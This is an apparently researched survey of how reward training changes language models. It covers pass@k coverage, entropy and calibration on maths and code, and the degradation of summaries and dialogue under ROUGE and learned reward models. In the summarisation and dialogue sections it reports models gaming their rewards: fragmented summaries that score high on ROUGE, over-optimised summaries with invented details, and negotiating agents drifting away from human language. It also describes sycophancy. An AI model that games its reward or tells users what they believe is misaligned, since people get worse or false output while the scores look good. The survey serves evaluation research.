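The first 150 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. A developer who looked only at pass@1 would keep training, although by then the tradeoff was poor for anyone who samples repeatedly.

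These figures also qualify the paper's claim that base models consistently score higher at large k. On MATH500, the model at step 150 scored a point higher than the base model at k = 256. Three of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared produced models that scored slightly above the base model's 69.1 on the Omni-MATH test. In this setup, moderate reward training did little damage to coverage, and most of the loss came from training further.

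Averages can hide which problems a model gains or loses, so Yue and colleagues also listed the problems each model solved. On the 30 questions of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest tasks, a model trained on code failed to solve four problems that its base model had solved, and solved one that its base model had not.

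Sampling more randomly did not restore the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained lower than the base model's. At equal entropy, the trained model's alternatives were evidently less useful than the base model's.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* repeated the main comparison with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and also found better accuracy without better coverage. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, with an average solve rate of 23.5% on a single sample, so training had made the model reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

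### Doubts about lucky guesses

Answer checkers in mathematics usually check only the final answer, so a model can score by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a program that guessed uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Some of a base model's coverage at large k could therefore come from lucky guesses.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* and proposed a stricter measure, *CoT-Pass@K*. It counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning behind it) are correct. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and to a version of that model trained with DAPO, a modified form of GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution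 several times, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

On the 2024 and 2025 AIME questions, the trained model stayed clearly ahead of the base model at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is especially useful because the questions appeared after the base model's training data ended. On MATH500 and AMC23, an easier competition set, the base model soon found valid solutions too, so the two models differed little. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest that its training, which used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, did not transfer to physics questions with answers in freer formats.

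Mistakes by the judge could distort these results in either direction. With hundreds of attempts per problem, a judge that occasionally approves bad reasoning will eventually credit the base model with a problem it didn't solve, which would make the trained model's lead look too small. A judge that rejects untidy but valid reasoning would make the lead look too large, because base models write less tidily. Wen and colleagues still found the lead under their strictest rule, which required every verdict to be favourable, but that rule also makes it more likely that valid reasoning is rejected for being untidy.

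Yue and colleagues had anticipated the guessing problem and read solutions themselves. Among the grade-school problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time, both models answered 25 correctly at least once. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. On AIME, after removing questions that were easy to guess, the researchers found valid reasoning for five of the base model's six clear cases. Guessing doesn't account for most of the base model's coverage in this sample, but there are very few AIME cases, and they come from a smaller model than the one Wen and colleagues tested.

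*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) sets a minimum success rate instead of judging the reasoning. Its measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the samples are correct. In the example with two problems, the trained model covers one problem at τ = 0.5 and the original covers none. At τ = 0.04, the original covers both. One correct guess in a thousand samples is too few to cover a problem at either threshold. A suitable threshold depends on how many attempts the user can make.

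Guessing is a weaker objection for code because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests, so the base model's lead on LiveCodeBench is harder to dismiss. But Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, a reward-trained model. Its developers report that it outperforms its starting model on a newer version of the same benchmark at up to 1,024 attempts.

### Longer training and harder problems

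Another objection is that most experiments stop too early or train on the wrong problems. The 2025 paper on ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reward training, argues that long training across many kinds of task lets a model solve problems that its starting model cannot. The recipe includes a KL penalty and periodically resets the reference model to keep exploration going.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested this problem by problem. They sampled both models equally, often thousands of times per problem, and counted the problems that only one of them solved. The second ProRL version solved 48 problems that its starting model didn't, and missed 175 that the starting model solved. Of the 48, 39 were outside mathematics, in areas such as logic puzzles. On one graph-colouring task, the trained model answered 96% of questions correctly on the first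 attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle types, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. On a leg-counting task, it scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but 30% with 1,024 attempts, compared with 40%.

Some problems would change from solved to unsolved, or the reverse, even without training, because a rare success may appear in one batch of samples and not in the next. Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain 48 gains and 175 losses. It could explain some of the closer results, such as 16 gains and 23 losses for a 14-billion-parameter model. Wu and colleagues report more losses than gains in every overall comparison, but the evidence is much stronger in some comparisons than in others.

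They also trained the same base model on the same dataset with either DAPO, a form of reward training, or supervised fine-tuning. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the reward-trained model solved 40.8% and the supervised model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the supervised model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the reward-trained model 55.2%. The data therefore contained enough information to widen coverage, though supervised training had an advantage because the model saw worked solutions.

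Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for losses that outnumber gains in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Training typically samples eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated solve rate is 1/8, and a model with that rate is practically certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. More training on the problem can't improve pass@256, but it can still concentrate the policy on the solutions it already produces most often, so most updates are wasted or harmful by this measure.

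In their 20-epoch run (an epoch is one pass through the training problems), pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some initially unsolved problems became solvable, but a larger number of initially solved problems became unsolved. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight answers had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that a fall in average coverage can hide real gains.

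They overstate how safe a single success is. A problem with a true solve rate of 0.5% will produce a success in eight attempts about 4% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 72%, so training could still help. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the losses will fall on this kind of problem, where correct answers are rare but within reach. In its simplified model with two modes, training can settle on the wrong mode before it has sampled a rare correct solution. A model that almost never solves a problem has little coverage to lose on it.

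Controlled experiments suggest that the choice of training problems matters. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used tasks graded by the number of operations they require. On tasks of 2 to 10 operations, which the base model already handled, reward training raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on tasks of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, raised pass@128 both on those tasks and on harder ones. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reward training straight from a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that reward training after supervised fine-tuning merely sharpens because the model has already seen solutions to the same questions.

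The replies refute any general rule that reward training can't extend coverage, but they don't show that ordinary training recipes preserve it. An evaluator should therefore save several checkpoints, measure pass@1 and pass@k at a large k for each, and list the problems the model newly solves and those it no longer solves.

### Six training objectives with the same data

Most of these studies compare models that differ in several ways, but Yu and colleagues varied only the training objective. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 mathematics problems, using eight samples per problem and the same optimiser for all models of the same size.

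The six objectives were GRPO, DAPO and four variants that manage entropy or use it to direct training. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov limit updates on the few tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. EP-GRPO uses the model's uncertainty to adjust how strongly it learns from each token. GTPO is meant to control entropy increases caused by penalising confident answers. All figures in the table are percentages. "One answer" is accuracy on MATH500 when the model always takes the most probable token, pass@64 uses the same benchmark, and retention is the effective number of valid strategies relative to the base model's.

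| Objective | 3B, one answer | 3B, pass@64 | 3B, retention | 7B, one answer | 7B, pass@64 | 7B, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 48.6 | 92.8 | 100.0 | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 64.4 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 72.8 | – | 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
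| EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

Final entropy did not predict accuracy. In the 3B runs, Clip-Cov ended with some of the lowest entropy and the best accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but was less accurate. GTPO drove token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the models trained with it still answered 61% of MATH500 questions correctly at 3B and 71% at 7B. Allowing 64 attempts raised the 3B model's success rate to 85.6%. Very small uncertainties at each token can add up over a solution of several hundred tokens, as the difference between token and sequence entropy suggests.

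Retention was a better predictor of coverage. Its rank correlation with pass@64 was 0.81 across the six 3B models and 1.00 across five 7B models. It did not predict single-answer accuracy. At 7B, DAPO had the highest accuracy even though it kept fewer strategies than any other objective except GTPO.

Yu and colleagues call the association exploratory. Each correlation rests on only five or six models, each trained with one random seed. With five models, two rankings would match perfectly by chance once in 120 times. At 3B, much of the pattern depends on GTPO, since the other five objectives score between 91.2% and 93.6% on pass@64, a difference of 12 problems in 500. Clip-Cov at 7B has no pass@64 result because training broke down, with answers growing until they hit the length limit and accuracy falling to 0.2%. The table uses a checkpoint from before the failure.

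A language model judged which solutions were valid and sorted solutions into strategies. Human reviewers audited the sorting, but the validity judgements still depend on the model. All the models tested also come from one family, so the results may not hold for others.

Retention of 84% to 100% can't be interpreted without the underlying counts, because the effective number of strategies can't fall below 1. If a model starts with an effective 1.2 strategies per problem and training leaves only one, the collapse is complete, but retention is still 83%. If it starts with five, 83% retention means that about four remain.

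### Why entropy falls without saying what was lost

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain the fall in entropy with a covariance. Before each token, a language model gives every candidate v a raw score z(v), called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. If an update changes the scores by a small amount Δz(v), entropy at that position changes by roughly

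$$\Delta H \approx -\text{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(v),\, \Delta z(v)\big)$$

When an update raises the scores of likely tokens relative to those of unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and an update adds 0.1 to the first token's score. The covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × ln 4 × 0.1, or 0.022. Entropy falls by the same amount, from 0.500 to 0.478.

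In an approximation by Hao and colleagues, rewarding a token lowers entropy if the token's probability exceeds $e^{-H}$, where H is the entropy at that position. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the threshold is 0.61, so rewarding the first lowers entropy and rewarding the second does not.

To predict entropy from the reward alone, Cui and colleagues assume a simplified update in which the score change Δz is proportional to the advantage A. The change in entropy then becomes $-\eta\,\text{Cov}(\log \pi, A)$, where η is the learning rate. Hao and colleagues tested this formula and found rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.08, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for their own. Yu and colleagues obtained 0.99 by using the score changes that actually occurred. The low correlations and the 0.99 can both be right, because the step from score changes to entropy is nearly exact,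 while the step from advantages to score changes depends on the optimiser and on everything else in the batch.

The covariance doesn't measure correctness, so the token with probability 0.8 could begin a valid proof or a common mistake. Accuracy can therefore be high when entropy is low, if the likely tokens are mostly right and training strengthens them. Yu and colleagues grouped tokens by whether the solution eventually succeeded. In failed solutions, a small set of tokens accounted for 70% to 99% of the positive covariance, compared with 5% to 18% in successful ones. These percentages measure concentration within each group, so they don't show which group contributed more to the overall fall in entropy.

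Entropy can also rise when training goes wrong. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, studied agents that act over many steps in simulated households and a simulated shop. Entropy first fell as the agents learned to format their actions correctly, then repeatedly surged and subsided. During the surges, the agents repeated sentences and chose product attributes that did not exist. Li and colleagues attribute the surges to the model representing right and wrong action sequences similarly, so that penalising a wrong sequence also makes right ones less likely. When likely, valid sequences lose probability, the covariance turns negative and entropy rises.

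### Confidence in right and wrong answers

When a person wants one answer, sharpening helps only if the model's most likely answer is correct. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. One way to measure its confidence in an answer is the share of repeated samples that give that answer.

A reward for correct answers does nothing to keep a model calibrated in this sense. Suppose that, on many similar problems, one candidate answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%, and the model can't distinguish the two cases. If it samples the answers in those proportions, it is calibrated and is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always gives the first answer, it is right 60% of the time, but its samples always agree. Reward training favours the second policy. Users then get more correct answers,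 but they can no longer tell from the agreement between samples that an answer has a 40% chance of being wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an early example. The pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but matched it less well after the later stages of training. Those stages included other changes besides human-feedback training, so the result can't be attributed to the reward alone.

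On some questions, recent reasoning models become more confident much faster than calibration would justify, though the studies measured how concentrated the answers were, not calibration itself. Wu and colleagues drew 32 answers per question and found that accuracy rose and answer entropy fell in every comparison. For ProRL, average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, while entropy over final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, equivalent to a drop from about 3.7 effective answers to 1.9. These averages can hide questions on which a model became reliably wrong, as happened with the hardest questions in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*.

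An evaluator can test whether the model's added confidence is justified by sampling many answers to each held-out question before and after training, grouping the questions by how strongly the answers agree, and checking accuracy in each group. If accuracy on questions with 90% agreement was 90% before training and is 70% after, the added confidence is misleading even if overall accuracy has risen.

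A model's confidence in a final answer is also weak evidence that its reasoning is sound. Wen and colleagues followed a DAPO run on training questions that the base model could sometimes solve. After 180 steps the model answered most of these correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of the correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning. These flaws hardly matter to someone who needs only the final answer, but they would mislead a student who copies the derivation or a company that has to audit it.

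### When programs differ

For code, an evaluator has to decide what kind of difference between programs counts. Take a function that returns the most common word in a text:

| Kind of difference | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | When two words tie, one program returns the word that appears first and another returns the one that comes first in the alphabet |
| Algorithm | One program sorts the words and counts the runs; another keeps a tally for each word as it reads |
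| Surface form | Two programs use the same method with different variable names, comments and loop styles |

Repeated sampling benefits from variety in the programs' behaviour and algorithms, but not in their variable names. If the instructions don't specify how to break ties between words and the tests expect alphabetical order, a model that always returns the first tied word will fail every time. Different algorithms help when one approach is too slow or breaks on an awkward input.

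Two models with the same pass@1 can differ widely in pass@10. A model with a 0.2 chance of solving each problem on each attempt has a pass@10 of 0.89, while one that always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@10 of 0.20. The second pattern can arise when a model uses the same approach to a problem on every attempt, so that more samples only repeat the same successes and failures.

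A team that maintains a large program usually benefits when a model's code stops varying in style, because consistent code is easier to read and review. The team may also prefer one familiar algorithm to five equivalent ones. But the design the model settles on may be a bad one. For example, a method that is fast enough for the tests may become too slow to use as the data grow, and a model with less varied output will put it in many places.

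A program's security depends mainly on how it handles inputs that the tests leave out. Suppose two programs paste a user's text directly into a database command, one with a loop and the other with a built-in function. An attacker can slip commands into both, so losing both would be an improvement if a safe version replaced them. If an unsafe version becomes the model's standard answer, the same attack may work on every product that uses it. This worry motivated the comparison of GPT-4's solutions with human ones on Codeforces. Because different algorithms can share the same flaw, an evaluator should first run security tests on the program the model now produces most often, and only then count the alternatives that training removed and test them against the same attacks.

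## Summarisation and dialogue: when the score rises and the text reads worse

A program can't check a summary or a chat reply as it can check an arithmetic answer, so the reward usually comes from a formula or a learned model that approximates a reader's judgement. Training can then raise the score while producing text that people dislike. The text may repeat itself, break grammatical rules, use a stock phrase in the wrong place or stop mid-sentence, and a reader can see these faults in a single output.

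### Why entropy can't show it

Entropy doesn't measure how well a summary is written. Suppose one summariser always answers a news story with "The council approved the budget on Tuesday" and another always answers with "Council approved. The budget. On." Both have an entropy of 0 for that story. A model with high entropy can also be spreading its probability over either twenty well-written summaries or twenty garbled ones.

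Repetition makes the training log even harder to interpret. Once a model has written the same sentence several times, it often becomes nearly certain to write it again. If the first 20 tokens of a reply have an average entropy of 0.5 and the next 80 are a loop with an average of 0.01, the average over the whole reply is 0.11. A developer would see token entropy fall from 0.5 by almost 80%, though the model is as uncertain as before about everything outside the loop.

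### Training on word overlap

In an early and clear case, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017, *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*) trained a small neural summariser, which predates today's large language models, on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The reward came from ROUGE, a family of scores for overlap with a human-written reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

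Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-L as the reward. The baseline was the score of the summary the model produced by always taking the most probable word, so a sampled summary gained probability only if it beat the model's default. They compared supervised training, reward training that started from the supervised model, and a mixture of the two:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{ML}}$$

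$L_{\text{ML}}$ is the supervised loss, which falls as the reference summary becomes more probable, and $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the loss for the reward. They set γ to 0.9984, but the two losses differ greatly in size, so this doesn't mean that the reward had 99.84% of the influence on training.

For each of 100 test articles, five crowd workers saw the article, the reference summary and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which summary was which. They scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the article's important parts.

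| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Reward training alone gave the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and by far the worst readability. Relevance fell too, so the workers were objecting to more than style. The mixed model kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and scored 0.28 higher than the supervised model on readability. The paper gives no margins of error for the ratings, so that difference may be noise, but the 2.58 drop in readability under reward training alone is very unlikely to be.

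The most common fault was a run of short, truncated sentences towards the end. One reward-trained summary of a Formula 1 report starts normally but ends in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and stray full stops. Its ROUGE-1 score was 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the supervised summary of the same article and 44.00 for the mixed one.

A summary made of disconnected fragments can earn a high ROUGE score. If the reference is "Hamilton finished ahead of Rosberg", ROUGE combines the share of the summary's words that match that sentence with the share of the sentence's words that appear in the summary.

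| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton beat Rosberg. | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ahead of Rosberg. Hamilton has. Finished. | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The second summary is barely English, but it scores higher on both measures because it contains every word of the reference. Training a policy on such a score would not favour the first summary.

Readable text can still be wrong. The mixed model's summary of the Formula 1 report has no stray fragments, but it calls the driver Jenson Button someone's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which makes no sense and has no basis in the article.

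These ratings don't measure repetition. Supervised summarisers of that period were already known for repeating phrases, so Paulus and colleagues blocked every model from using the same three-word sequence twice in a summary. The filter would have hidden many of the loops that reward training introduced. An evaluator has to test the model with such filters off to see what training did to it, and with them on to see what users will get.

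The paper reports neither entropy nor variety across samples, so it shows that fluency fell but not whether the policy also narrowed. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the reward-only scores out of its comparison because of the poor readability, and *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) used the mixed loss in all its reward training to keep the text readable.

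### A learned reward pushed too far

Replacing ROUGE with a model of human preferences helps a great deal, up to a point. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They trained a reward model on about 65,000 human choices between pairs of summaries, then used it for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

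Moderate optimisation improved the text. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of an optimised 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the original posters, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Labellers gave the top overall mark to 45% of the summaries from an optimised 6.7-billion-parameter model and to 20% of those from its supervised counterpart. Coherence, which they rated separately, also improved.

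Part of the improvement came from the trained models writing longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over supervised training. After they controlled for length, people still preferred that model's summaries to the originals about 65% of the time.

They then tested how far the reward model could be trusted. They trained policies against an earlier version of it with different KL penalties, so that some stayed close to the supervised model and others moved far from it. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. As optimisation increased, human preference first rose and then fell, although the reward model predicted further improvement. At the highest levels of optimisation, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

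The over-optimised summaries in Conjecture's post come from this paper, which prints eight of them beside the originals. All eight contain the phrase "negatively effecting" and a misspelling of "thought-wise". They still convey the rough gist of each post, but their shared template adds false details. One summary turns someone who was laid off and wants to find motivation into a "kid" who puts off getting a job for "medical reasons", which the original summary doesn't mention.

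A reader can tell from one of these summaries that the writing is bad, but has to compare several to notice the repetition. For example, a landlord who won't repair a fridge and a person in debt are both accused of stubbornness in nearly the same words. The paper doesn't report the policy's entropy, but it gives the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model, where training started, as 250. If that figure is in nats and the summaries are about 50 tokens long, the divergence is about 5 nats per token, so each token was on average about 150 times as likely under the trained policy as under the supervised model ($e^5$).

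Measuring that kind of strangeness automatically, by the text's probability under a separate language model, might catch gibberish, but it doesn't rank good summaries. When labellers chose between two summaries from a model trained on human feedback, the log-probability under a supervised model matched their choice no more than half the time. ROUGE matched it about 57% of the time on pairs from supervised models and about 50% on pairs from the feedback-trained model. The learned reward models did somewhat better on the feedback-trained pairs, at 62%.

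### Variety within one post and across many

The eight summaries above share a template although they describe different posts. A model can also narrow its summaries of each post without imposing a template on all of them. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the two kinds of narrowing separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the same Reddit posts and human choices, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. For any diversity measure D,

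$$\text{PerInput} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(\{y_{i,1}, \ldots, y_{i,16}\}), \qquad \text{AcrossInput} = D(\{y_{1,1}, y_{2,1}, \ldots, y_{N,1}\})$$

Here $y_{i,j}$ is the j-th summary of post i and N is the number of posts. The per-input score compares summaries of the same post, then averages over posts. The across-input score compares summaries of different posts, using one summary per post.

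RLHF greatly reduced per-input diversity compared with supervised fine-tuning, as measured by distinct word sequences and embedding distance. It also reduced across-input diversity on both measures, but by less than 0.1. The contradiction score showed no meaningful difference in either per-input or across-input diversity.

GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the RLHF model above the supervised one on Reddit posts and on news articles, which neither model had trained on. The large loss of diversity, among summaries of the same post, is mostly harmless to someone who reads one summary of each post, since those summaries ought to resemble each other. The small loss, across different posts, could bother someone who reads fifty summaries in a row. Kirk and colleagues call this result the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's outputs alike even when the inputs differ. The small loss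 could also be harmless, because a consistent format, such as two complete sentences every time, would lower the diversity score too, and many readers would welcome it.

They also tested whether the reward model or the training on it was responsible. In *best-of-16* sampling, the supervised model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, with no further training. This kept across-input diversity at or above the supervised level on the first two measures, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those of the RLHF model. So the reward model's scores don't produce the sameness by themselves. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because best-of-16 can move a policy by at most about 1.8 nats of KL divergence (ln 16 − 15/16) from the distribution it samples, while reinforcement learning can move it much further, as it did with the policy at 250.

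In initial experiments on general instructions, where replies are longer and closer to chat, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity. They doubt that this result means much because they suspect their measures suit short texts. RLHF models also write longer replies, which distorts most diversity scores.

### Dull replies and drifting language

Dialogue models gave repetitive replies even before anyone trained them with a reward. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, worked with models trained to predict the next line in about 80 million exchanges from subtitles. Such models tend to answer "I don't know" to almost anything, because the reply is common in the data and fits many contexts. When two copies of a model talked to each other, they got stuck. One conversation began with "Where are you going?" and soon became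 an endless exchange of "See you later."

Li and colleagues designed a reward against this with three parts:

- *Ease of answering* is high when a supervised model would be unlikely to respond with any of eight listed dull replies.
- *Information flow* compares a speaker's consecutive turns and equals minus the logarithm of the cosine similarity between their vector representations. Repeating a line earns 0, while a similarity of 0.5 earns 0.69.
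- *Coherence* adds the log-probability of the reply given the conversation to the log-probability of the previous line given the reply. "I don't know" does badly on the latter because it could follow almost anything, whereas "I'm 16" makes "How old are you?" easy to guess.

Coherence got half the weight and the other two got a quarter each. It was included partly to stop the model from getting a high reward for ungrammatical text. Two copies of the model then held simulated conversations of up to five turns, and training raised the probability of replies that led to more reward later.

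The paper reports longer conversations and more interactive replies. In one sample, the trained model answers "How old are you?" with "I'm 16. Why are you asking?", and the conversation continues for several turns. But it ends with the same two lines that the baseline conversation got stuck on, one of which is on the list of dull replies. This suggests that the reward postponed the dull ending without removing it, though a single sample doesn't show how often this happens.

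This reward could also create a new stock phrase. A question is easy to answer, so a model that added "Why are you asking?" to every reply might score well on the first part of the reward. The repetition penalty compares only consecutive turns of the same speaker, so it wouldn't apply to the same question repeated across different users.

Rewarding agents for the outcome of a conversation can make their dialogue drift away from human language. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis and colleagues trained agents to bargain over a few objects, with the value of the final deal as the reward. The dialogue drifted when they updated both agents, so they kept one fixed as a supervised model trained to imitate people. The drift probably happened because two agents that learn together only have to respond usefully to each other, and the reward didn't depend on whether a person could understand them.

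In a 2019 paper on chatbots, Jaques and colleagues penalised the policy for drifting from its pretrained version. Stiennon and colleagues credit that work for their own KL penalty, which they say also encourages variety and helps keep the policy from collapsing onto a single mode. But over the range Kirk and colleagues tested, a stronger penalty lowered both quality and per-input diversity. The fall in diversity must eventually reverse, because an overwhelming penalty would keep the policy at the supervised model, which is more varied.

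### One conversation and many users

A chatbot should avoid repeating itself from turn to turn, stay consistent with each user, and adapt to different users. Dhingra cites work suggesting that reward training handles adaptation poorly because it averages over many people's preferences and produces one policy for everyone.

Entropy can separate adaptation to users from inconsistency. If U is the user's history, x the latest message and Y the reply, then

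$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y; U \mid x) + H(Y \mid U, x)$$

The *mutual information* $I(Y; U \mid x)$ measures the variety that depends on who is asking. The other term measures the variety that remains when the same user asks again.

Suppose a vegetarian and a meat-eater ask a model equally often what to cook. Before training, the model picks one of four dishes at random, regardless of who asks, so the entropy of its suggestions across both users is ln 4, or 1.39. After training, it always suggests lentil curry to the vegetarian and roast chicken to the meat-eater. Entropy has halved to 0.69, but the model is more useful because the remaining variation comes entirely from the difference between the users. If training had led it to suggest lentil curry to both, entropy would be 0 and the meat-eater would be worse off.

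Making responses depend more on the user isn't always good. Dhingra describes *sycophancy*, where a model agrees with whatever the user believes. A sycophantic model would tell one user that a vaccine is safe and another that it is dangerous, which raises the mutual information between user and response. An evaluator therefore has to check that facts which should stay fixed are the same for every user before counting differences between users as adaptation.

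### What recent models still do

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that ordinary reward training still reduced variety on the same kind of Reddit summaries and on a set of general instructions. Adding a bonus for novelty raised average output diversity by 7% to 18% for two small Llama models. Karouzos and colleagues found even larger losses in Olmo 3's news summaries. Some of that narrowing was probably useful, because summaries of the same article should agree on its main points.

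The evidence on fluency is more indirect. The finished Olmo models' news summaries nearly always beat the reference summaries in a judge model's comparisons, which would be surprising if the text were as broken as in 2017. But the references are easy to beat. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred even the first three sentences of a CNN or Daily Mail article to its reference summary. A win rate also combines readability with accuracy and coverage, so it can't show whether readability rose or fell.

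Repetition can still appear during training. The developers of Hunyuan-MT added a penalty for it in 2025, and in 2026 Li, Im and Li saw agents repeat sentences when entropy surged. The finished systems may not share these failures, and milder monotony may be more common in finished chat models. Dhingra cites studies that link low token-level surprise and an even rhythm to text that readers recognise as AI-written, with smooth sentences and a repetitive structure. Such text is grammatical, so a test for errors would pass it.

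Outputs can also grow more alike while a quality score stays stable. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) relays a case from agents in live use in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. The account doesn't link the fall to reward training, but a team that tracked only accuracy would have missed it.

### A reading test

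An evaluator can look for these failures by having people read the outputs in several different arrangements.

Several people should read a mix of unlabelled outputs from the reference model, the trained model and human writers, each to the end and beside its source. They should rate readability separately from accuracy and coverage, because a model that learned to copy titles would look excellent on readability alone. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers once gave a copied post title, "Screwed up with boss... what should I do?", full marks for coherence and accuracy but only 3 out of 7 for coverage. Each output needs more than one reader, because even the researchers on that project agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If 2% of outputs contain a loop, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one, so rarer faults need a larger sample or an automatic search for repeated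 phrases. Reading outputs one at a time will also miss that they are too similar to each other, since each may be fine by itself.

Readers can compare 8 to 16 outputs for the same prompt, looking for differences other than wording. For summaries, agreement on the main facts is a good sign, and readers should look closely at any contradiction. For chat, they can repeat the comparison with several invented user histories to see whether replies differ between users and stay consistent for each one. This method will miss an error that appears in every output. It also can't show whether a shared phrase comes from the prompt or also appears in outputs for other prompts.

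One test is to run the same few hundred prompts through the reference model and the trained model, taking one output per prompt. The evaluator looks for openings, layouts and phrases that have become much more common after training, then reads twenty outputs in a row. Both models need the same prompts because similar prompts produce similar outputs from any model. This comparison would have exposed the over-optimised Reddit summaries immediately. It won't detect a model that gives every prompt its own fixed reply, and phrase counts won't detect a structure that recurs in different words.

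One check is to compare outputs of similar length, or to estimate how preference changes with the difference in length. If the trained model's advantage disappears, readers or the reward model may have favoured longer text. The larger reward model in Stiennon and colleagues' study had this bias. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators. Controlling for length can also hide a real benefit, since a longer summary may be better because it covers more. It also won't detect padding if both models pad equally.

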